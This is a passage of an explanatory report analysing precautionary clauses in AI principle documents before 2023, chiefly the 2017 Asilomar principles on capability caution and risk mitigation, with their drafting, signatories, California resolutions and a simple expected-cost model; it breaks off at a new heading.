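# Capability caution and risk-proportionate mitigation in AI principles before 2023

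## What makes a clause precautionary

Between 2016 and 2022, companies, governments, universities and campaign groups published dozens of short lists of norms for artificial intelligence, under names such as charter, declaration, guidelines or principles. This report calls them all *principle documents*. Most were voluntary. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 84, of which 88% were released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, with smaller numbers from research institutions, intergovernmental bodies, non-profits and professional societies. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had produced its own. The period ends with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Before then, writing about highly capable AI was mostly about systems that nobody had built.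 By March 2023 the dispute was about products on sale, and industry leaders were signing an open letter that called for an immediate six-month pause in development, though no pause followed (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

A *precautionary clause* is a sentence that tells someone how to act or plan when a harm is possible but not established. Many principle documents mention caution, but counting the mentions can mislead. Jobin and colleagues found non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, in 60 of their 84 documents, but they filed precaution under that heading along with security, safety and prevention. A company that promised only to keep its software secure would be among the 60. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades over precautionary clauses, nearly all of them about pollution, fisheries, chemicals or the climate. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues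 (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, trace the idea back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s. The tools from that debate apply equally well to clauses about AI.

### The four parts

In 1999 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin compared published versions of the precautionary principle. He found that most of those that call for action share four parts: a threat, uncertainty about it, an action, and a command to respond to the threat with that action.

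The threat is the harm the clause addresses, here townspeople falling ill from their water. The uncertainty lies in the evidence. Two of ten water samples contained traces of the solvent, and nobody has shown how it got there or whether so small a dose makes anyone ill. A clause needs some uncertainty of this kind to be precautionary. If the tests had settled the matter, Sandin and colleagues would call it prevention. The action might be to move the tanks. The command is how strongly the clause recommends the action, and it often depends on one verb, as in the difference between "the factory must move its tanks" and "the factory may move its tanks."

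Threat and uncertainty together form the *trigger*, the fact or finding that makes the clause apply. Anyone applying a clause has to know which hazards it covers, how much evidence short of proof is enough, which measures it provides for and how binding they are. Sandin and colleagues found that most versions of the precautionary principle specified no level of evidence. A rare exception was Sweden's chemicals legislation of 1985, which required a "reasonable scientific foundation".

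Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* uses only three parts: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Steel treats how binding the recommendation is as a separate matter that depends on the context. This works for environmental law, where a statute or treaty sets how binding a precaution is. A voluntary document has no such backing, and readers must judge its force mostly from the drafters' choice between "must", "should" and "may", so Sandin's fourth part is worth keeping.

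The parts also depend on one another. In Alan Randall's general form, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, evidence stronger than *E* that an activity raises a threat more serious than *T* requires a remedy more potent than *R*. Randall wants remedies to produce information as well as protection, and he would set *E* and *T* lower for remedies more likely to do both. On that view, a few more water tests need very little justification, much less than closing the factory does.

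### Rio, Wingspread and the burden of proof

Two texts from the 1990s are the usual examples of weak and strong precaution. Governments adopted the *Rio Declaration* at a United Nations conference on environment and development in 1992. Under its Principle 15, a state facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment. The principle rules out this excuse but doesn't require any particular measure. A government could comply with it while leaving the solvent where it was because moving it cost too much, but not because the science was unsettled. Sandin and colleagues call this an argumentative version, since it limits the arguments that people may use, and they contrast it with prescriptive versions, which call for action.

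*Weak precaution* is the view behind Principle 15: uncertainty about a harm is no reason to put off action against it.

The Wingspread Statement came out of a January 1998 meeting of 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), one of the conveners, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The command is positive, in that people should take precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect. Unlike Rio, the statement also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

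The party with the *burden of proof* must supply evidence and loses the decision if that evidence is insufficient. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the tests on the well are inconclusive. If the town has to prove harm, the factory can carry on, but if the factory has to prove safety, it must remove its tanks. Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof. Under it, the factory's defenders cannot use ignorance as a reason for delay, but the factory does not have to prove anything.

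In SEHN's account, the Wingspread participants supported the shift because risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had caused the damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri with another argument, based on incentives. A firm may avoid investigating its product's risks if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. Requiring the firm to show safety before it can sell gives it a strong reason to run the tests.

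The Wingspread text does not specify how much proof is enough. SEHN's own gloss, that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", sounds like a demand for certainty, which no one could meet. The more defensible reading requires evidence up to some stated threshold. On that reading, *strong precaution* is the view that an activity must not go ahead until its proponents have shown it to be safe enough. The Wingspread sentences do not quite state this, but the effect is much the same, because a proponent who carries the burden of proof and cannot meet it loses. Sandin and colleagues dislike the labels "weak" and "strong" because they suggest a difference of degree, when a rule about arguments and a rule about actions differ in kind. Their objection is reasonable, although the labels remain in use.

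### When the probabilities are missing

Precaution is meant mainly for cases in which nobody knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes or experts dispute them. Cost-benefit analysis needs those probabilities because it multiplies each possible outcome's value by its probability, adds up the results for each option and selects the option with the highest total. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the outcomes and their probabilities are known, of *uncertainty* when the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing or imprecise, and of *ignorance* when even the list of outcomes is incomplete.

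An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what difference this makes. Option A yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly. Option B yields 15 or 5. One rule that philosophers have proposed as a precautionary principle is *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst case. It selects A, since 6 is more than 5. Now let *p* be the probability that things go well:

- expected value of A: 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + *p*
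- expected value of B: 15*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 10*p*

B has the higher total whenever *p* is greater than 1/9. At *p* = 0.99 the totals are 6.99 for A and 14.9 for B, so choosing A for its better worst case would mean giving up a great deal for very little protection. But suppose one group of experts puts *p* at one half, which favours B, and another puts it at one twentieth, which favours A. If neither group can show the other to be wrong, the calculation can't settle which estimate to use. Splitting the odds evenly for lack of anything better would give an answer, but Sven Ove Hansson, another Swedish philosopher, warns against treating real-world unknowns as if they came with known odds, a mistake he calls the tuxedo fallacy.

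Not everyone accepts that precaution needs its own principle. Sunstein (2005) argues in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* that balancing costs against benefits is a better foundation. Others point out that an expected-value calculation already gives great weight to even an unlikely catastrophe, because the harm is so large. But that calculation still requires an estimate of the catastrophe's probability. Druzin and colleagues find no scientific consensus on the probability of human extinction from AI, so they invoke the precautionary principle.

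### The triviality and paralysis objections

Critics of the precautionary principle usually make what Steel calls the dilemma objection. They say that weak precaution is true but trivial, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before guarding against a serious danger, and that strong precaution is incoherent, because precautions carry dangers of their own.

Even some defenders of precaution support the charge of triviality. Sandin and colleagues concede that a ban on arguments from ignorance "does not seem very demanding", and they set argumentative versions aside as philosophically uninteresting. Steel disagrees. He reads weak precaution as a constraint on decision rules, which excludes any rule that leaves decisions stalled when the science is uncertain. That excludes cost-benefit analysis wherever usable probabilities are lacking, so weak precaution is not trivial.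 The historical record also counts against the critics. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, documents repeated cases in which people cited the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulating something that later turned out to be harmful. Steel also checked the cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. He found that often no regulation had followed, or only something mild and easily reversed, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

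So the weak form, which forbids using uncertainty as a reason to wait, does have an effect, but only where someone is actually giving that reason.

The paralysis objection comes mainly from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) rejects the strong form because "it leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids any course with a possible risk forbids them all. For example, prescribing antibiotics before an operation guards against infection but also helps resistant bacteria evolve, so the principle would require surgeons both to prescribe them and to withhold them.

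One reply is that no serious version has so sensitive a trigger. Sandin and colleagues found no authoritative text that demands action without any evidence of a hazard, and they suggest adding a probability threshold below which decision-makers may ignore a danger. Their example is an imaginary food dye with a one in 10<sup>19</sup> lifetime chance of causing cancer. A threshold would exclude the dye, but as Steel observes, it would not help the surgeons, because antibiotic resistance is a well-evidenced harm and likely enough to exceed any sensible threshold.

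Stephen Gardiner responds by keeping maximin but restricting it to cases that meet four conditions: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the people deciding care little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could end in an unacceptable outcome, and the threats are credible. His everyday example is buying insurance, which nobody finds paralysing. Steel objects that the choice is easy under these conditions, and that almost any decision rule would lead to the same one. Gardiner's version avoids incoherence, but it offers little guidance in hard cases and so is again close to trivial.

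Steel's own answer is a test of consistency: the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. A rule that bans whatever might possibly cause irreversible harm would ban the solvent. But the factory would then switch to a substitute that might possibly cause irreversible harm too, so the rule would forbid the ban as well as the solvent, and is no use here. The remedy is to make the rule require stronger evidence, but only as much as is needed to remove the contradiction. A rule to replace whatever there is some scientific evidence against would work, provided there is such evidence against the solvent and none against the substitute. Among the precautions that pass the test, Steel prefers the cheapest, so proportionality limits precaution from the start.

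A standard of evidence answers Sunstein's argument when the evidence is better for one harm, that of going ahead or that of holding back, than for the other. The *Late Lessons* studies suggest that this is usually the case. When the two harms are equally grave and equally well supported, no standard of evidence can separate them, and the choice has to rest on something other than precaution.

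## How the Asilomar principles were written and what they say about risk

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 norms that came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, organised the conference. Most of the principles concern research practice and ethics, including funding, privacy and responsibility for harm. The last five, headed "Longer-term Issues", include the precautionary clauses and deal mainly with AI much more capable than any that existed in 2017.

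### Drafting by survey

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI from other people's reports, looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of principles. Before the conference, they asked attendees for improvements and additions in a survey, and revised the set substantially. At Asilomar, small breakout groups went through the new version, adding several principles, improving some of the old ones and in several cases writing competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version. At least 90% of them supported each principle on the final list.

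Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who took part, told Conn (2017) in *Patrick Lin Interview* that he supported the institute's work because it was something like a meta-analysis of earlier proposals from Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House.

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names nearly 160 participants. If all of them answered the final survey, the 90 per cent threshold meant that about 16 objectors could have kept a wording off the list. A rule like this works against strong wording. One breakout group might propose "developers must not train a system until an outside body has found it safe", and another "developers should take care over safety". Almost anyone who accepts the demanding sentence can accept the mild one too, since it asks for nothing extra, but plenty of people will accept only the mild one. If a fifth of the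 room objects to the outside body, only the mild one passes.

Vague wording also helps a principle pass, because people who disagree can each read it in their own way. The institute published comments on principle 19, about the limits of future AI, from two signatories who accepted it despite their different views. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle but disliked what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was coming very soon. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought people should assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and prepare for it. The institute's account leaves out the rejected versions, so it is impossible to say how much the 90% rule removed.

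Even with the rule, the word "must" appears in three of the 23 principles, each time with a word of degree. The use of personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty, mitigation must be "commensurate", and control measures must be "strict". These words leave open how much is required, which makes the principles easier to agree to.

### Principles 19 to 23

Principle 19 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Capability Caution", states that because there is "no consensus", "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Principle 20, "Importance", states that advanced AI could bring about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and so deserves "commensurate care and resources".

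Principle 21, "Risks", contains the norm of *commensurate mitigation*. Under this norm, all risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future.

Principle 22 covers AI systems designed to copy themselves or to undergo *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round can speed up the next. Where the design could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity", the systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Under Principle 23, "Common Good", developers should build *superintelligence* (AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, "rather than one state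 or organization".

Sandin's four parts of a precautionary clause (threat, uncertainty, action and command) show how much the five principles differ.

| Principle | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Capability caution | None | "No consensus" on upper limits | Avoid strong assumptions about those limits | "should" |
| 20 Importance | A "profound change", good or bad | "could" | Plan and manage with commensurate care and resources | "should" |
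| 21 Risks | Risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential" | Implicit in "risks" and "expected impact" | Commensurate planning and mitigation | "must" |
| 22 Recursive self-improvement | Implicit: rapid growth that people cannot control | "could lead to" | "Strict safety and control measures" | "must" |
| 23 Common good | Implicit: one state or organisation takes the benefits | None | Develop superintelligence only for shared ideals and everyone's benefit | "should only" |

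Only principles 21 and 22 have all four parts, and in principle 22 the reader has to work out why rapid growth would be dangerous. Its trigger is also narrow, covering only systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves. If developers built an ordinary programming tool and then found that it was speeding up their own AI research, it would arguably fall outside the principle.

Capability caution is closer to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, since it too only limits the arguments people may use. Someone who plans on the basis that AI will never do a certain job breaches principle 19, regardless of what else they do. The common good principle has the strictest wording of the five, because "only" makes it a ban with an exception. But the exception depends on the developer's purpose, so a company with admirable aims could satisfy it without any evidence that its system was safe. None of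 the five principles assigns the burden of proof, so none amounts to strong precaution.

In a statute, "must" creates a duty and "should" usually only recommends. The Asilomar principles are voluntary, so there the two words differ only in emphasis. Still, the use of "must" for risk mitigation and self-improving systems suggests that the drafters cared more about these than about avoiding strong assumptions on the upper limits of AI capabilities.

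Principle 21 also does not say who is responsible for mitigation, only that risks "must be subject to" it. The capability caution principle does have a subject, "we", but that might mean the signatories, AI researchers or everybody. The drafters were more specific elsewhere. Principle 5, on avoiding races, is addressed to "Teams developing AI systems", and principle 9 to "Designers and builders". Because principle 21 names no one, laboratories and governments can each read it as the other's job.

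No one enforces the principles either. Nobody decides whether a company's mitigation was commensurate with the risk or its controls strict, and nothing happens to a company that falls short. Lin attributed part of the difficulty to the field itself. Doctors, lawyers and architects have required training and professional codes, he told Conn, but anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer, which makes it hard to impose a code of ethics on the industry. He thought norms were "much better than nothing" but expected "a rough ride" if they were the main defence.

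### Who signed, and who refused

After the conference, the institute invited people to sign the principles. By June 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed, according to figures a Californian legislator quoted in a resolution that month (CalMatters, *ACR 96*, 2023). The total of 5,720 matches the count on the institute's page.

The signatories included people who ran AI companies or would later do so. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind; Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023; Jeff Dean of Google; and the well-known academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It does not name Dario Amodei or Ilya Sutskever, but other lists of signatories do. Both were at OpenAI when they attended the conference, and they later co-founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, respectively.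 Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke on a conference panel about AI and law, but the 2018 announcement does not name him as a signatory.

Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and ethics, refused to sign the principles. He had attended the institute's previous conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, but the organisers did not invite him to Asilomar. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the list called for transparency in only two situations, when an AI system has caused harm and when one takes part in a judicial decision. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system. Without this disclosure, he wrote, "the public has to trust technology elites" to follow the principles and to resolve their ambiguities sensibly. He cited Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in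 trade-secret software, as a warning.

His objection applies especially to commensurate mitigation. To judge whether a laboratory's precautions match a risk, an outsider must know what the system can do and what the laboratory has done about it. Only the laboratory knows both, and it has the most to gain from finding its own precautions adequate.

Hibbard expected the objection that publishing how advanced AI works would help people who want to misuse it. He argued that data mattered more than algorithms, and that governments could detect a dangerous project by its use of computing power, electricity and network capacity. Such detection would be difficult, particularly once a system exists and someone can copy it. But the objection applies to only part of his proposal, since a developer could disclose a system's purpose and safety test results without publishing its code.

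### The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA

Asilomar already had a place in the history of science policy. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) traces that history to 1972, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed to insert genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Techniques for joining DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA, alarmed other scientists. In 1974 a committee under Berg published an open letter asking scientists to halt such research until they understood the hazards better, which led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

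In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar for four days to agree on how to lift the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They recommended containing the new organisms with physical and biological barriers. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for the work it paid for.

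The biologists therefore had most of what principles 19 to 23 lack. Their rules named specific safeguards, applied to specific laboratories, and had a funder's backing. The moratorium also gave anyone who wanted to resume work a reason to agree on safeguards. AI developers had not paused their work in 2017, so they could endorse the principles and carry on as before. The institute did not call for a pause until March 2023, six years after its conference.

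Blue and Hogan object to the 1975 example itself, and do not conclude that AI should have followed it more faithfully. They argue that it lets the people who develop a technology decide which of its risks are up for discussion and leaves everyone else to accept the result. They draw on Ben Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, who argues that shared ideas of the public good, and not only the people who stand to profit, should shape technology. Some of the biologists also came to doubt the model. At a meeting 25 years after the 1975 one, which many of the original organisers attended, participants agreed that it no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had become so powerful.

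Blue and Hogan consider the 2017 AI conference worse than the 1975 meeting, which publicly funded scientists had led. The 2017 conference brought together wealthy people and institutions with a financial stake in AI. Musk, for example, was both a sponsor and a speaker. Berg himself warned in 2008 that this kind of self-governance would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Blue and Hogan also argue that the list promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, and so drew attention away from documented harms such as racism and surveillance.

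The 1975 meeting has some merit as a model. Laboratory safety improved afterwards, and Berg credited the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. This is a weaker defence of the 2017 list, because nobody in 2017 knew how to contain a superintelligence. A better defence is that the AI conference was broader than Blue and Hogan allow. They list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among those conspicuously absent, but Conn identifies her in the group photograph. Another critic, Kate Crawford, spoke on the law panel, and the policy panel included speakers from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Blue and Hogan also describe much of the programme as concerned with getting around regulation, but the law session was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. In addition,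 18 of the 23 principles fall outside the longer-term section.

The main objection still holds after these corrections. The organisers chose whom to invite, so the 90% agreement was only among their guests, and outsiders could sign the list but not change it. Yet a more representative meeting would not necessarily have written stronger clauses. More varied groups usually agree on less, so under a 90% rule the wording might have been even weaker. Getting both wider participation and firmer commitments would have required a different decision rule, such as a majority vote, and the institute could not then have presented the list as a near-consensus.

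### California's two resolutions

An elected legislature endorsed the principles only once, when California passed Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, an effort led by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley. According to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly passed it on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August, and it entered the official record on 7 September. The Future of Life Institute announced that California had "adopted legislation", which overstated the resolution's effect. A concurrent resolution expresses the opinion of both houses. Under California's constitution the Legislature can make law only by passing a bill, so the resolution gave developers no duties and state agencies no powers. The institute acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

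Assemblyman Josh Hoover tried again in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, with Assembly Concurrent Resolution 96. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) describes it as "virtually identical" to the 2018 text. The resolution would have expressed the Legislature's support for the principles "as guiding values", and its only instruction was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the author. No organisation registered support or opposition. The analysis also notes that the measure did not specifically address the threat of human extinction, which AI company leaders had warned of that May, even though it reprints in full principle 21, which refers to existential risks.

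The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023. Nine days later the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, which is the last recorded action. CalMatters lists the resolution as failed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but that was the day the two-year session ended, and Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) shows no Senate vote.

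CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023) records a third resolution from that year citing the same principles. It would have urged the federal government to impose a moratorium of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its preamble quoted principle 20, on the profound change that advanced AI could bring. The proposal went to the Assembly's privacy committee in May 2023 and got no further. Two months later the committee voted ten to none for ACR 96, which included principle 20 but no moratorium.

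## Capability caution and the refusal to assume a ceiling

Principle 19, the *capability caution* norm, advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities because there is "no consensus". A *capability ceiling* is a level of performance that someone assumes AI will never pass, or will not pass within a stated time. The principle applies both to ceilings without a date, such as "no machine will ever write a great novel", and to ceilings with one, such as "no machine will do a plumber's job before 2050".

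### What the sentence asks for

The sentence does not specify what the missing consensus is about, but presumably it is how far AI can go, and experts did disagree about that. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, reported that some experts expected human-level AI or better within a couple of decades, while others thought nobody would ever build it. But a claim that AI has a ceiling needs evidence, which agreement among experts does not guarantee. If most of the field came to agree, on thin evidence, that AI could never do original science, the principle's stated reason would no longer apply, just when the warning was most needed. A proof, on the other hand, establishes a limit even if people dispute it, so relying on one is not making an assumption. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every possible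 program, whether it will ever stop running.

The norm only rules out certain beliefs. A government could comply fully by deleting "AI will not replace doctors" from its workforce plan and changing nothing else. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration at least mentions protective measures.

Principle 19 also covers only upper limits. It does not apply to a minister's announcement that AI will run every hospital by 2030, which makes a strong assumption about the minimum AI will achieve. It does not cover mistakes about how fast AI will improve or what existing systems can already do, either.

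Conn's explanation of the principle goes well beyond its text. Until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, she writes, it is "safer to assume that there are no upper limits", and people need to plan accordingly. Asking for evidence instead of consensus is an improvement, but she also adds a call for planning, which the principle never mentions, and turns giving up one assumption into adopting the opposite one. A town that doesn't know how high its river can rise can avoid a strong assumption by leaving the question open, but if it assumes the river can rise without limit, it can't build a high enough wall.

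### Why people agreed with it

Conn quotes five researchers on the principle. All five agreed that people should not assume upper limits on AI capabilities, but their reasons would lead them to act quite differently.

Dan Weld appealed to scientific modesty, telling Conn that as a scientist he was against "strong or unjustified assumptions about anything". On this reading, the principle applies ordinary good practice to AI, and it can be called trivial, just as weak precaution can. It can also be defended in the same way, because prominent people had been announcing ceilings on AI's capabilities for decades, and AI systems went on to pass many of them.

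Stefano Ermon of Stanford also began with modesty, saying that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present, so predictions about the next hundred years deserve caution. But he concluded that when prediction is this hard "it's better to play it safe", so Conn groups him with Roman Yampolskiy, who wanted to plan for the worst. Ermon's conclusion needs another premise, because not knowing how capable AI will become doesn't show whether overestimating or underestimating it would be worse. Until someone has compared those mistakes, it is unclear what playing it safe would involve.

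Yampolskiy based his advice to prepare for maximally capable AI on cryptography and complexity theory, where, he said, the default is to assume the worst case. If that assumption is wrong, "we will still be in great shape." *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, a blog post by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written widely on risks from future technology, similarly advises designing for the most awkward possibility instead of the most reassuring one. For a project manager, the awkward possibility is that nothing works, so pessimism about technology looks conservative, but for someone worried about safety or social effects, it is that the technology succeeds radically and soon. For example, someone testing a new explosive should stand well back rather than assume that it will be weak.

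Yampolskiy's comparison with cryptography supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Cipher designers assume a clever attacker who knows how the cipher works, but they also assume a limit on the attacker's computing power. Almost no cipher in everyday use would survive an attacker with unlimited power, who could try every key. Designers set the limit generously, which they can do because a longer key requires little extra computation. The equivalent for AI would be to plan for systems much more capable than those that seem likely. This is more demanding than Weld's modesty but much less demanding than planning for a maximally capable system.

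Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM Research, supported the principle for nearly the opposite reason. He thought it entirely possible that machines could do what human intelligence does, and he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". His reasoning conflates a belief about how far AI can go with a restriction on how far people allow it to go. The two have some connection, since funders won't pay for work on a goal they believe is out of reach. But a regulator could accept that AI might become extremely capable and restrict it for that reason.

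Banavar's colleague Francesca Rossi expected great benefits from AI that augments human intelligence rather than replacing it, and did not "see any upper limit" in that area. She was endorsing a warning against strong assumptions about limits, but her own remark came close to assuming there were none.

Yampolskiy would have used the principle to argue for precautions, while Banavar would have used it to argue against holding the technology back. Its wording doesn't support one position over the other.

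### What it costs to be wrong

A small decision problem shows what capability caution contributes and where Yampolskiy and Weld disagree. Suppose a government is deciding whether to prepare for an AI system that can do most skilled work, including the design of weapons. Let *p* be the probability that such a system arrives within the planning period. Preparing costs *c* whether or not the system arrives. If it arrives and the government has not prepared, the loss is *L*. Assume for now that preparation prevents the whole loss.

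| | The system arrives (probability *p*) | It does not arrive (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | *c* | *c* |
| Do not prepare | *L* | 0 |

The expected cost of preparing is *c* and the expected cost of not preparing is *pL*, so preparing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 200, this threshold is 0.5%. If the government puts *p* at 5%, not preparing has an expected cost of 10, ten times the cost of preparing.

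Assuming an absolute ceiling means setting *p* to zero. Then *pL* is also zero, however large *L* is, and preparing is never worthwhile. Capability caution rules out this assumption but does not supply a value for *p*. An official who puts *p* at 0.1% expects a loss of only 0.2 from doing nothing, and can decline to prepare without claiming that the system is impossible.

Yampolskiy's "great shape" describes the top right cell of the table, where people have prepared for a system that never comes. They have lost *c*, so his claim is true if *c* is small. An emergency plan and some research grants would cost little compared with the possible loss. But if the system is maximally capable, it is hard to name a precaution that would work, and preparing might mean not building advanced AI at all. Then *c* includes the medicines, scientific results and income that people give up, and a society that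 gave them up needlessly would not be in great shape. With *c* at 50, the bar rises to 25%.

Preparation may also fail. If it prevented only a tenth of the loss, it would save 20 instead of 200, and the bar would rise from 0.5% to 5% even with *c* still at 1. This problem especially affects worst-case planning, because any given safeguard is less likely to work against a more capable imagined system.

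Weld's objection is also about *c*. He feared that the principle would draw attention to superhuman AI and away from dangers he thought bigger and nearer, such as mass job loss or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans. In the table's terms, *c* includes the harm that people working on one danger would have prevented by working on another. Suppose preparing takes 1 in salaries and diverts staff from work that would have prevented harm worth 20. Then *c* is 21 and the bar is 10.5%. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes much the same case eight years later, arguing that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

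How much attention one danger takes from another is an empirical question, and Weld raised the worry without estimating the size of the effect. His own examples also give some support to capability caution. AI will displace more workers as it becomes more capable, and a system that could kill people on a national scale at a terrorist's command would have to be very capable. A planner who assumed a low ceiling would therefore underestimate both dangers. Some preparation also helps with more than one danger. Tests of whether a system can help someone make a weapon are useful whether the threat is a terrorist or the system itself, so it would be wrong to count all the effort they take as effort spent on the more remote danger.

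The principle gives no date, but Weld's complaint that it hinted at superhuman AI very soon raises the fair question of whether preparation could wait. Let *w* be the chance that a clear warning comes early enough for the government to prepare then. If the system arrives, waiting costs *c* with a warning and *L* without one, so the expected cost of waiting is *p*[*wc* + (1 − *w*)*L*]. With *p* at 5% and the original figures, a 90% chance of a warning gives an expected cost of 1.045, slightly more than the cost of preparing at once. A 95% chance lowers it to about 0.55. Waiting can therefore be better, but only for someone who has good reason to expect a warning, and that person should pay somebody to watch for it. Sandberg's post similarly allows that where a harm is possible but uncertain, people should try to prevent it "or at least monitor what is going on".

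### How much evidence a ceiling needs

To justify doing nothing in the original example, the government would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the system will not arrive. If the possible loss were 2 instead of 200, it would only have to be more than 50% sure, even if the forecast and the evidence for it were the same.

Philosophers of science discuss this as *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. They argue that the consequences of an error affect how much evidence a claim needs before anyone should accept it. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic illustration in 1953. Declaring a drug free of lethal amounts of a poison requires much stronger evidence than declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

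Principle 19 leaves "strong" undefined, but inductive risk gives it a usable meaning. An assumption is too strong for a decision if it leads people to act as though *p* were below the bar when the evidence doesn't show that it is. The same confidence can therefore be acceptable in one plan and reckless in another. A health ministry that assumes AI will never help anyone make a dangerous virus needs far better evidence than a publisher who bets that AI will not write good novels within ten years, because the ministry is risking a great many lives and the publisher is risking some money.

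The post on maximal awkwardness comes close to this in discussing the burden of proof. It observes that in uncertain cases people tend to place the burden on the other party rather than on "the side where a mistaken belief would be ...". If the dangerous belief is that AI capabilities have a low ceiling, those who assert it should supply the evidence. This burden would apply to claims, not projects, so a developer could meet it by making no claims about limits and still build whatever it liked without showing that it was safe.

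Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let whoever has to decide weigh the consequences. On that view, a forecaster who says "2%" has assumed nothing, and principle 19 addresses the wrong people. Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a forecaster who reports a probability accepts the claim that it is about that size, and that how carefully the forecaster should check that claim still depends on what is at stake.

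Jeffrey's division of labour had a more practical problem for AI in 2017, because experts' views ranged from "within decades" to "never". An official who relied on one expert's figure would have been choosing whom to believe. But if preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%, estimates of 5% and 90% support the same decision. Only an estimate very close to zero would change it, and such an estimate requires a strong assumption about an upper limit. The case for capability caution is therefore strongest when the possible loss is very large and preparation requires few resources, and much weaker when preparation requires many.

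### Assuming that limits are absent

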